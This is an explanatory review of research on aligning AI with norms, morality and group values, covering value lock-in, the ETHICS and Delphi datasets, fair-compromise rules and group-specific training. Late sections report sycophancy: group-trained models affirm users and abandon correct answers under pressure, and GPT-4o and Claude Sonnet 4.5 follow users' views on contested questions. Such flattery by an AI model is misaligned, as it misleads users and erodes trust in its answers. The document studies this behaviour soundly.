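Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate how preferences and standards can differ with the example of a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy this, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot ought to do it. The researchers suggest that copyright holders could have a veto, however many users are in favour.

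They also argue that ordinary preference training already follows standards to some extent, because raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than whether they would personally like to receive it. On this view, the contractors who judged InstructGPT's responses were mostly applying a standard for good assistants, and their choices were evidence of what that standard requires.

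Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant for general-purpose chatbots. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what the user wants and leaves hard choices to the user. It puts the user's deeper values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and refuses to harm others.

The case for negotiated standards is largely practical. People who could never agree on how to rank every possible outcome may still agree on a few rules. Competing companies also have more reason to accept limits that benefit them all than to build a system that serves everyone impartially.

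If negotiation fails, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers work out what people would have agreed to. Each group can run its own system if it hardly affects outsiders, and otherwise the parties can at least try to agree on minimum safety standards. The hypothetical agreement is the weakest of these suggestions, because someone has to decide how much bargaining power each party would have had, and the result may depend on that decision.

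Role-based standards partly determine whether alignment should be general or targeted. If the city runs a chatbot to tell residents about its plans for car-free streets, the chatbot's role requires it to give a fair account of every district's view. If a suburban residents' association runs one to help write campaign letters, it should argue for the suburbs, within limits that protect everyone else. The same language model could do both jobs, and neither developer would have to calculate an average resident's preferences.

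But someone still has to define the role and decide who counts as affected. People who live outside the city but work there might want a say in the city's chatbot, for example. Communities can also have different standards for the same role. People in one country may expect a medical chatbot to give patients bad news directly, while people in another may expect it to involve the family first. The developer then again has to choose whose expectations to follow.

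The choice is therefore easiest for narrow roles with settled rules, such as driving. It remains difficult for a general-purpose chatbot, which has few such rules and serves users from many communities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant is.

### Does following norms freeze them?

A common worry is that a model trained on today's norms will keep them in place. This could happen on the suburban street, where two outcomes are stable. Either 90 households mow because they expect one another to, or only the 20 that like short lawns mow. A chatbot that tells every new resident "people here mow their lawns" is accurate, but it strengthens the expectations that keep the 70 reluctant households mowing.

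Tomašev and colleagues, whose model of value lock-in has assistants pull people back towards their past values, calculated how large a similar effect could be. When conditions change steadily, a person's values lag behind them by

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w) time steps

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the person, and w is how quickly the person adapts. With the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24.

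The effect grows if society's norms also respond to what people currently value. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because assistants slow change in people, who then slow change in their institutions. If institutions adapt to people as quickly as people adapt to conditions, norms change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, or at a third of that speed when the assistants' pull is included at its default settings.

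The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment. When a person's values are far from those that suit current conditions, the assistant influences the person less and updates its picture of them faster. Both changes are necessary. In a simulated social shock, an assistant that only reduced its influence kept an outdated picture of the person and later moved them back towards their old values.

This would be hard to put into practice because the assistant would need to know which values suit current conditions, and people disagree about that. In the model, anyone who resists a new norm counts as maladapted, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance is sometimes morally necessary. They add that updating too quickly could make an assistant's behaviour unstable. All of these results come from equations and simulated people, so they show how lock-in could happen but not how strong it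 is among real users.

The simulated assistants learn each person's own values, so the danger is not specific to norms. Any model can hold people back if its target is out of date. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, people often adapt what they want to what is available, so preferences can also preserve existing practice. Someone who has never seen a street without cars may not ask for one. Replacing norms with preferences would not remove the problem. Negotiated standards are easier to revise deliberately, if people keep negotiating after the model is released.

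The simulation also suggests a risk that groups with different norms will converge on values that suit none of them. For example, if the best values for two groups are +1 and −1 on some scale, both groups end up at 0 when social influence is strong enough. Tomašev and colleagues found that values set centrally by a developer can also pull groups together, even when social influence is weak.

How much a model keeps norms from changing probably depends on what it has learned about them. A model that has learned only the rule can only repeat it, but one that has also learned people's expectations and private wishes could tell the street's residents that 80 of the 100 households would rather let the grass grow. If the 70 households that mow reluctantly believed this and expected others to act on it, the number that mow could fall from 90 to 20, and the chatbot would have helped change the norm.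 This is a prediction from Bicchieri's account, not an experimental result.

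## What does alignment require when it is treated as a matter of morality?

A social norm depends on people expecting one another to follow it, but people usually think of a moral rule as binding no matter what others do. Someone who believes that torture is wrong would not change their mind if they learned that all their neighbours approved of it. A developer who treats alignment as a moral matter therefore has to find out what people believe and then decide whether believing it makes it right. The first large datasets mostly avoided the second question by including only cases on which nearly everyone agreed.

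### Cases on which nearly everyone agrees

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) presents ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 scenarios that tests whether a language model can predict widely shared moral judgments. In the section on justice, the model judges whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable. In the section on deontology, the ethics of duties, it judges, for example, whether someone can refuse a request to walk a dog because it went out half an hour ago. For virtue ethics, it identifies the character traits a person has shown. For utilitarianism, which judges everything by well-being, it decides which of two situations is more pleasant. For commonsense morality, it reads a narrator's account of something they did and predicts whether people would say they clearly should not have done it.

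Hendrycks and colleagues wanted only clear-cut cases. They avoided asking crowdworkers about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, had other workers relabel each scenario, and discarded scenarios with low agreement. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong. They kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed. They also removed highly political or sexual stories.

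Besides the famous controversies, this selection can leave out the views of small minorities. A rule that requires 95% agreement can accept a verdict that every member of a 4% minority rejects, and the cutoff in Collective Constitutional AI has the same weakness. The dataset also drew on English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Annotators in India matched the official answers to the commonsense test 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues see the mismatches as a sign of cultural disagreement, though some may have been mistakes. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese ethics dataset, also excludes cases on which its raters split. Two datasets built this way could contradict each other even if each contained only cases that are uncontroversial in its own country.

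In the original 2020 results, now outdated, the best model averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder version, compared with 24.2% for random guessing. GPT-3, which was given only a few examples instead of being trained on the dataset, averaged 39.3% and 32.3%.

Leaving contested cases out of the training data does not stop a model from answering them, and better benchmark scores would not solve this problem. In one early experiment, researchers trained a model on the utilitarianism section of ETHICS to score situations, using the same logistic formula as a reward model. They then gave it a trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a train so that it hits one person instead of three. The model scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and leaving it alone at −7.9, so it favoured the utilitarian answer. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, and ETHICS was supposed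 to exclude them.

It would help if a model could at least recognise a contested case. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 stories on which Reddit voters had split. They measured how often a model was less certain about a controversial story than about a clear one. The three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%, where chance is 50%.

### Delphi and its critics

Delphi, the model that Ammanabrolu and colleagues used to steer game-playing agents, outputs a moral judgment on almost any everyday situation. It classifies killing a bear as "wrong", killing a bear to save a child as "okay", and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. According to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), its training data includes Social Chemistry and the commonsense part of ETHICS. The judgments in that data came mainly from educated,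 white crowdworkers in the United States.

The design follows a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. A theorist would collect many people's judgments about particular cases, look for the patterns they share, and extend those patterns to new cases. The researchers started from cases instead of principles for two reasons. They thought AI systems could not apply abstract rules well when the rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. They also thought scientists should not impose their own principles on everyone else. The second reason still holds, but the first is weaker now that developers train models on written constitutions.

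A developer could collect moral judgments from one country or from the whole world, so the same method could serve either targeted or general alignment. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) leaves the choice between universal and local standards to "collective social decisions".

Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, both now old models. Part of Delphi's lead probably came from having been trained to give the kind of answer the test required. GPT-3's accuracy rose to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data.

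Jiang and colleagues tested the model Delphi on sentences that combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of all the sentences and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers reworded the sentences to say that people *should* have the right, Delphi disagreed with 0.2%. The model may have learned that poor people are often denied rights in practice and that most people think this is wrong.

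Delphi also output "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, members of the public soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi's website, which added a disclaimer within days.

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that fixing such errors would not be enough. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of what people believe, not of what they ought to believe. Talat and colleagues reply that calling an action wrong already prescribes how people should behave. A developer could partly answer this by rewording the output, for example to "most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong". But when a system acts on the verdict, as the game-playing agents did, the majority's belief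 becomes a rule for the system's behavior, however the developer words it.

Their second objection is that it is a category error to treat morality as something that can be estimated by averaging opinions. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come very close because the ox has a weight and the errors cancel out. In parts of Europe, a majority holds prejudices against Roma people, and a model trained on typical opinion there could learn those prejudices as moral truths. Talat and colleagues add that societies revise their morals through debate, which an automatic verdict leaves no room for. This point is stronger against a system that makes decisions on its own than against one that reports opinions, since a report could start a debate.

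### Morality that varies between groups

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, explains many moral disagreements as differences in how much weight people give to particular concerns. It originally identified five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys of Americans, liberals gave most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weighed all five more evenly. A later version split fairness into equality and proportionality, making the six concerns that Freedman used for the simulated jurors from different centuries.

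A single answer to a moral question can hide differences in how people weigh moral concerns. Talat and colleagues report that Delphi called cleaning a toilet with a national flag "indefensible". Someone who cares only about harm may see nothing wrong with this because nobody gets hurt, while someone who gives weight to loyalty may see a serious offence. To align a model with one of these people, a developer needs to know how that person weighs harm and loyalty, and a dataset that keeps only the cases on which everyone agrees contains little information about this.

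Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied by region. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries and stronger in a mostly Latin American cluster.

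The visitors were volunteers with internet access, so they did not represent their countries. But even a perfect sample would not settle whether a carmaker should morally follow the majority's preference. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already concluded in 2017 that a car must not choose between people by age. If most Germans would rather save a child than a pensioner, a car that follows their preference breaks a rule meant to protect everyone equally.

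### Does a group's belief make something right?

The German example illustrates the general objection that a society's moral beliefs can be wrong. Shen and colleagues define alignment with values as AI doing what people morally ought to do, "as defined by individuals or society". But many societies once accepted slavery, and a model aligned with their beliefs would have defended it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, traces the objection to the distinction between facts and values. No quantity of facts about what people do or believe can establish what anyone ought to do.

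Relativists about groups hold that an action is right for a group's members if the group's morality approves of it, and that there is no further standard by which to judge the group. Targeted alignment would then be the only kind that makes sense for moral questions, and a model that matched a community's moral beliefs would do everything morality requires.

The position implies that someone who campaigned against slavery in a society that approved of it was mistaken, at least until enough people had changed their minds. It also doesn't settle what is right for a person whose country and faith disagree. Gabriel rejects what he calls a naive form of cultural relativism because it would let whoever happens to govern a territory decide how people there use AI, even to support oppressive practices.

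A developer can respect local morality without being a relativist. Gabriel points out that shared moral beliefs help a community cooperate and settle conflicts. This gives developers a practical reason to align a model with those beliefs in most cases, but not when they support serious harm.

### A shared minimum

Another answer is to apply a minimum set of rules to every version of a model and let groups' moralities differ beyond those rules. Human rights are the most obvious candidate for the minimum. Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement on principles among people who accept them for different reasons. One person may support a right to life because life is sacred, another because governments owe it to citizens, and a third because such rights reduce suffering. Gabriel notes that scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian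 thought.

It is difficult to decide how many human rights to include. Rights against violence and interference have wide support, but they only rule actions out and give a model no guidance on choosing among the actions that remain. Rights to goods such as health care and education give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, so it isn't obvious what they require of a chatbot.

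Agreement on general words can also be misleading. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics codes, which found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but differed on what these terms mean and how to apply them. Private companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented.

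Jiang and colleagues applied a minimum of this kind. When they tested Delphi, they assumed that everyone has every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted any disagreement as an error, whatever crowdworkers might have said. They then collected new judgments on questions that the public version of Delphi had answered badly, many of them about social justice. Training Delphi on these judgments reduced its failure rate on the original test sentences from 1.3% to 0.7%.

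They also built a hybrid system that combines Delphi's verdicts with ten fixed moral rules, such as a rule against killing. The system handles a phrase like "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" in four steps:

1. It breaks the phrase into parts, here "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It gets Delphi's verdict on the whole phrase, on each part and on paraphrases, and adds the verdicts of any fixed rules that apply.
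3. It marks the verdicts that contradict one another.
4. It finds the most consistent combination and takes its answer from that.

The approach resembles Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, in which judgments about cases and general principles correct each other.

A shared minimum only partly answers the objection. Principles that people in many traditions accept are less likely to reflect one society's prejudice, and a rule against killing applies even when a majority wants someone killed. But the minimum is still justified by agreement, and people in many traditions once agreed on things that almost everybody now condemns. Its defenders can reply that some rights are valid whether or not anyone accepts them, but then agreement no longer justifies the minimum, and they need another argument for people who reject it.

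### Principles that are fair to people who disagree

Gabriel gives two reasons why developers should not look for the true moral theory and build it into their models. The first is that every major theory in the Western tradition either has consequences that seem clearly wrong in some cases or leaves too much undecided. The second is that even if a developer found the true theory, evidence and argument alone probably wouldn't persuade everyone else. Reasonable people would still disagree, and a powerful AI system that enforced one doctrine would dominate those who rejected it.

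Gabriel therefore argues that developers should look for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair, rather than try to determine which morality is true. An overlapping consensus on human rights is one possible source of such principles.

A second source is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Since they could be anyone, they have no reason to favour one group. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He suggests more tentatively that they would value human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off, an idea that maximin turns into a training objective.

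Developers could also use votes, either by continuously combining people's moral views or by asking people to debate and vote on a few basic principles. Gabriel prefers the second approach, because individuals' views are often inconsistent and no voting rule satisfies every reasonable condition. A public vote also shows that people have actually endorsed the principles, which a thought experiment can't do.

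Gabriel developed the idea further with Geoff Keeling in a 2025 paper that describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that two popular goals for AI, to follow the user's intentions and to be helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system affects several people. For example, an AI agent that negotiates rent for a landlord also affects the tenant. People in the tenant's position have a claim to a justification they could accept without sharing the landlord's or the developer's values. Gabriel and Keeling think that principles from a fair process can provide this justification, and that different uses of AI may call for different principles.

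On this view, the objection is correct, but a developer does not have to settle what is right. The developer needs principles they can justify to the people affected, and a fair process can supply these even if some participants are mistaken about morality. Gabriel still worries about errors that a whole society shares, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

Gabriel's approach starts from the premise that people are free and equal, so it is not neutral between all moral beliefs. A community that believes women should obey men, or that unbelievers should have no say, would reject the process from the start. But the premise is a much smaller moral claim than a complete moral theory, and people with very different outlooks can accept it.

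### Adding up values or reaching agreement

Fair principles still have to say what to do when every option suits some groups better than others. A utilitarian adds up how much each option is worth to everyone and picks the largest total. A contractualist looks for the option that everyone involved could agree to. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which approach matches people's sense of a good compromise. If uₐ(c) is the value of option c to group a, and bₐ is the group's size as a share of the population, the two rules choose the option with the largest

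utilitarian sum = Σ bₐ · uₐ(c)

Nash product = Π uₐ(c)^bₐ

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, is one common way to formalise contractualism. It lies between the utilitarian sum and maximin, and corresponds to α = 1 in the welfare function that Bakker and colleagues used to choose group statements.

The participants, all adults in the United States, imagined that a health department wanted their opinion on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three groups by different amounts, for example by reducing waiting times or the cost of a medical visit. In the main set of scenarios, the groups were the same size and every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. Here is an invented case of that kind, with the group sizes left out because they are equal:

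| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 101 | 1 | 203 | 10,201 |
| B | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |
| C | 101 | 1 | 1 | 103 | 101 |

A has the highest sum but gives the third group almost nothing. That very small value lowers A's product much more than its sum, so B has the highest product. The same happens in the city with the car-free streets. With the values from the discussion of fairness, closing the centre outright has the highest sum, although it is worth nothing to the suburbs, and closing it with exemptions has the highest product.

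Participants chose the "best compromise" from each set of three. Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw an area chart, which makes the sum easy to see, a volume chart, which does the same for the product, or both. In the scenarios where the two rules disagreed, each version of the survey collected 216 answers:

| Charts shown | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
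| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |

The product won clearly every time, even with the chart designed to make the sum stand out. The result without charts is the least reliable, because many people seem to have struggled with the bare numbers. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of people who saw no chart chose it, compared with 64% to 76% of those who saw one. Participants also preferred the product's choice when it differed from that of maximin or of a utilitarian sum with a penalty for inequality.

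The wording may have increased support for the product. A "compromise" suggests that everybody gets something, and people asked for the best policy might have given more weight to the total. The preference was also found only in the United States, and the objection about group beliefs applies to it, because a rule is not fair just because Americans like it. The preference is still relevant to Gabriel's project, which needs principles that people would accept, because developers often use the sum without considering an alternative.

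The choice between the two rules matters more often for some sets of options than for others. The rules disagreed in 17% of scenarios with benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101, but in only 0.7% of 12,600 cases based on the Moral Machine.

The product has an advantage when groups measure value in different units. If one group multiplied all its values by ten, every option's product would grow by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same, whereas the sum would shift towards that group's favourite. But the product, like maximin, depends on where each scale starts. If every benefit in the table were 100 points higher, A's product would be 4,080,501 and B's would be 3,442,951, so the rule would switch to A. A developer using the product therefore has to decide what each group would have without an agreement, and the groups may disagree about that too.

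## What is gained and lost by training a model for one group?

Training a model on one group's judgments usually brings its answers somewhat closer to that group's most common answers. The same amount of training helps some groups much more than others, and it can change how the model responds to requests unrelated to the training data. Members who disagree with most of their group may not benefit.

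### Different raters produce different models

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The responses came from an "uncensored" model without the usual safety training, so some were very offensive. The researchers told the model to write some responses as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person would.

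When several people rated the same response, they gave different ratings about 85% of the time. Some of this disagreement followed group lines:

| Raters compared | Quality | Difference in the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | −18% |
| Men with women | Stereotypical bias | −21% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% |
| Black with White raters | Emotional awareness | +44% |
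| People aged 51 to 60 with those aged 18 to 30 | Helpfulness | −41% |

These are differences in odds, which look larger than the differences in the share of raters who agreed. If half of the women agreed that a response was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that 45% of the men agreed. If half of the White raters found a response emotionally aware, about 59% of the Black raters would. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

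Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models, each on one group's ratings. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. On average across the seven models:

- Liberals' feedback led to emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than conservatives' feedback did.
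- White raters' feedback led to emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher than Black raters' feedback did.
- Women's feedback led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than men's feedback did.

A difference of 0.049 means GPT-4o-mini classified about five more responses in every hundred as emotionally aware. The effects were specific to the quality people had rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's. Scores on a general knowledge test rose for some group-specific models and fell for others, by at most 4.5 percentage points, with no clear pattern.

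### A better score by whose standard?

Black and conservative raters were more likely than White and liberal raters to call a response emotionally aware, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. This is probably because training on generous ratings leads a model to produce responses that GPT-4o-mini would score lower.

The lower scores therefore show that these models fit GPT-4o-mini's standard less well. That standard may be closer to some groups' than to others', so the scores don't establish that the models serve Black or conservative users worse. To test this directly, researchers could ask Black raters to compare the model trained on Black raters' feedback with the one trained on White raters' feedback.

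The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts, who agreed with it 85% of the time on 50 responses. With so few responses, the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Even perfect agreement with two experts would not show that GPT-4o-mini is equally close to every group's standard.

### People in the same group disagree

A group average can also be a poor guide to the group's members. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha:

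α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black raters. At 0.38, raters of the same sex disagreed 62% as much as they would have by chance.

Disagreement within groups can easily be much larger than the difference between them. Suppose 50% of women and 45% of men call a response toxic. Two randomly chosen women will disagree about it half the time, and so will a randomly chosen woman and man. Satisfying every woman with a model trained for women would be about as hard as satisfying everyone with a shared model.

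Alpha doesn't show why people disagree. Some of the disagreement may come from different values, and some from careless ratings or different interpretations of a word like "toxic".

### Does it help to keep the disagreement?

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained the seven models on everyone's toxicity ratings and varied how they handled disagreement. There were 5,475 of these ratings, covering 1,761 responses. The number of labels in this table follows from those totals and from how often raters disagreed:

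| Treatment of the ratings | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average them and round to the nearest point on the scale | Up to 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | Up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | Up to 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that more inclusive training makes models safer.

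But keeping every rating provides about three times as many labels as taking a majority vote, and about 20 times as many as requiring unanimity. The very small effect of the unanimous ratings may be mostly due to the lack of data.

The amount of data doesn't explain everything, because averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it gives each response only one label, as majority voting does. Averaging keeps some information about how toxic people found a response overall, but it removes their disagreement. If three people rate a response 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if all three had chosen 3.

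Majority voting often loses that information. Each response had about three raters using a five-point scale, so there was often no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, which probably explains why majority voting did hardly better than keeping one person's rating. Collapsing the scale to two points also weakened the effect of training, from −0.242 to −0.198.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for collecting graded ratings and keeping contested examples, but much weaker evidence that minority views survive training, because a fall in average toxicity doesn't show that they do. All seven models were uncensored versions, so they probably had more room to improve than an ordinary chatbot.

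Training on ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness reduced toxicity less than training on toxicity ratings alone (0.159 compared with 0.243), and it did not improve emotional awareness significantly more. With the same combined data, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to one prompt, reduced toxicity by only 0.020.

### Unequal gains and side effects

A model that learns what a group likes to hear might also learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or affirm a user at the expense of accuracy or honest judgment. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, measured how much closer group training brings a model to the group's opinions and how it changes the model's sycophancy.

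In one study, researchers adapted four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 US groups, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods: naming the group in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on replies that argued for the group's most common poll answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which also used replies arguing for other answers as rejected examples. This made 156 versions.

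The researchers measured the gain with 265 poll questions that they had kept out of training and rewritten as ordinary messages to a chatbot. They checked how often each model favoured the group's most common answer. Averaged over all groups and models, the rate was 40% before any adaptation, 41% with the group's name in the prompt, 45% after supervised fine-tuning and 47% after DPO.

DPO improved the average match for every group, but by very different amounts:

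| Group | Original models | After DPO | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans doubled even though both groups had the same number of training examples on the same questions, so equal data doesn't guarantee equal results. This doesn't prove that the method is unfair to Republicans. Their opinions may be further from what the original models had learned, or Republicans may disagree more among themselves.

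The models learned about particular groups, not just popular opinion. On questions where two groups had different most common answers, DPO increased how often a model chose its own group's answer from 29% to 41%. The model chose the other group's answer about as often as before (28%, down from 29%).

For the other side of the comparison, Zhao and colleagues used seven measures of sycophancy. Three measured how strongly the model affirmed Reddit posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, how fully it accepted their accounts, and how far it avoided giving a plain opinion. The other four used factual questions to measure how much a user's stated belief changed the model's accuracy, how much accuracy the model lost when the user misled it, how often it gave up a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?", and how that challenge changed its overall accuracy. The test prompts named a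 group only when naming one was the adaptation method.

Group training had mixed effects on sycophancy. After DPO, models trained for Democrats tended to affirm the Reddit authors more than the original models did, but they became less likely to accept the authors' accounts of events. Models trained for Republicans affirmed the authors less than the original models did. When challenged, the Democratic versions changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 10% of questions, on average, compared with 13% for the Republican versions.

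An average sycophancy score can hide changes in the individual measures because they partly cancel out. For nine of the 52 models trained with DPO, the average barely moved even though at least one of the seven measures had shifted by more than a standard deviation.

Some of these shifts may not be flattery. In one post, the poster had left work for hours to be with a grandmother in hospital, then clashed with a supervisor over a lunch break. The reply from the model trained for Democrats supported the poster, while the reply from the one trained for Republicans supported workplace policy. The most similar item in their training data was a poll question about cutting working hours for family reasons, and the two groups' most common answers to it differed. Each model had probably learned its group's opinion about work and family and applied it here, which looks like sycophancy when the user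 shares that opinion.

Supervised fine-tuning made every model more direct, by more than one point on a five-point scale, while DPO changed the models' style much less and usually matched the group better. The researchers trained each version only once, so some differences between groups could be due to chance in training.

Models trained for people in general can be sycophantic too. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out that a model can match the population's range of opinion by agreeing with each user in turn. A chatbot could tell both supporters and opponents of car-free streets that they are right. Its answers would look balanced overall, but neither side would hear the other's case. In a small test of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models tended to follow the user's view on contested questions, and scored poorly on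 changing their position in response to reasons rather than pressure.

### Can neutral conversations pass on a country's opinions?

The models in the sycophancy study learned from explicit opinions. A group's judgments about everyday conversations might also reflect its opinions. If so, a developer could align a model with a country without meaning to.

One small experiment tested this using chatbot ratings from the PRISM dataset. The researchers kept only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial topics. They extracted about 600 preference comparisons from each of four countries: the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train a separate copy of a very small Qwen model on each country's set, then compared the four models' answers to GlobalOpinionQA's poll questions with people's answers in each country.

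The models did not reliably match opinion in the country whose participants had trained them. All four were closer to American and British opinion (similarity scores of about 0.74) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). The model trained on British judgments matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the model trained on Chilean judgments did.

The two versions differed slightly in style. For example, the American version used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British version used more questions. But a classifier that used 22 features of style could tell them apart only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy varied so much between tests that the 3-point difference could easily be chance.

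The result makes a large hidden effect less likely, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The model had only half a billion parameters, and 600 comparisons may be too few to change the opinions it expresses. A larger model trained on far more data could behave differently.

### Flattening and caricature

Models trained for different groups should preserve the real differences between those groups. They can fail by making the groups seem too similar (flattening) or too different (caricature). The risk is especially serious when researchers use models in place of survey respondents, because the simulated answers may then shape conclusions about real people.

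Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, developed a score for both errors. For each question, they work out the average of all the countries' answer distributions, then use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far each country is from that average. The score compares the result for simulated people with the result for real ones:

score = (average divergence among simulated countries) / (average divergence among real countries)

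A score below 100% indicates flattening and a score above 100% indicates caricature. Here are some invented answers to a yes-or-no question in two countries:

| Source of the answers | "Yes" in country 1 | "Yes" in country 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Flattened simulation | 55% | 45% | 6% |
| Caricature | 90% | 10% | 484% |
| Simulation that swaps the countries | 30% | 70% | 100% |

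The score changes roughly with the square of the gap, so it exaggerates both errors. The flattened simulation still has a quarter of the real gap, and the caricature has twice the real gap. A more serious weakness, which Chae and colleagues acknowledge, is that a simulation can get every country wrong and still have a perfect score, as the last row shows. The score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy.

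The researchers used four open models to simulate 300 people per country, answering questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test. The results depended heavily on how they described each person:

| Description in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the country where the person was born and lives | 184% to 501% |
| A one-line description, assigned to a country and expanded into a profile | 44% to 99% |
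| A detailed profile covering demographics, personality, beliefs and lifestyle | 14% to 59% |

Naming only a simulated person's country produced caricatures, while detailed profiles flattened the differences between countries. But the researchers drew the profiles' traits from the same list for every country. That alone could have given a simulated Kenyan and a simulated Australian much the same beliefs, so detail may not always flatten differences.

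The detailed profiles also did best on most of the usual measures of accuracy, which compare each country's simulated answers with its real ones, so a researcher relying on those measures would often have chosen the method that most reduced the differences between countries. To see why, Chae and colleagues moved every country's real survey answers 20% of the way towards the average. The divergence between countries fell to 62% of its original level, but the error this added was only 0.5% of the typical error in the models' answers.

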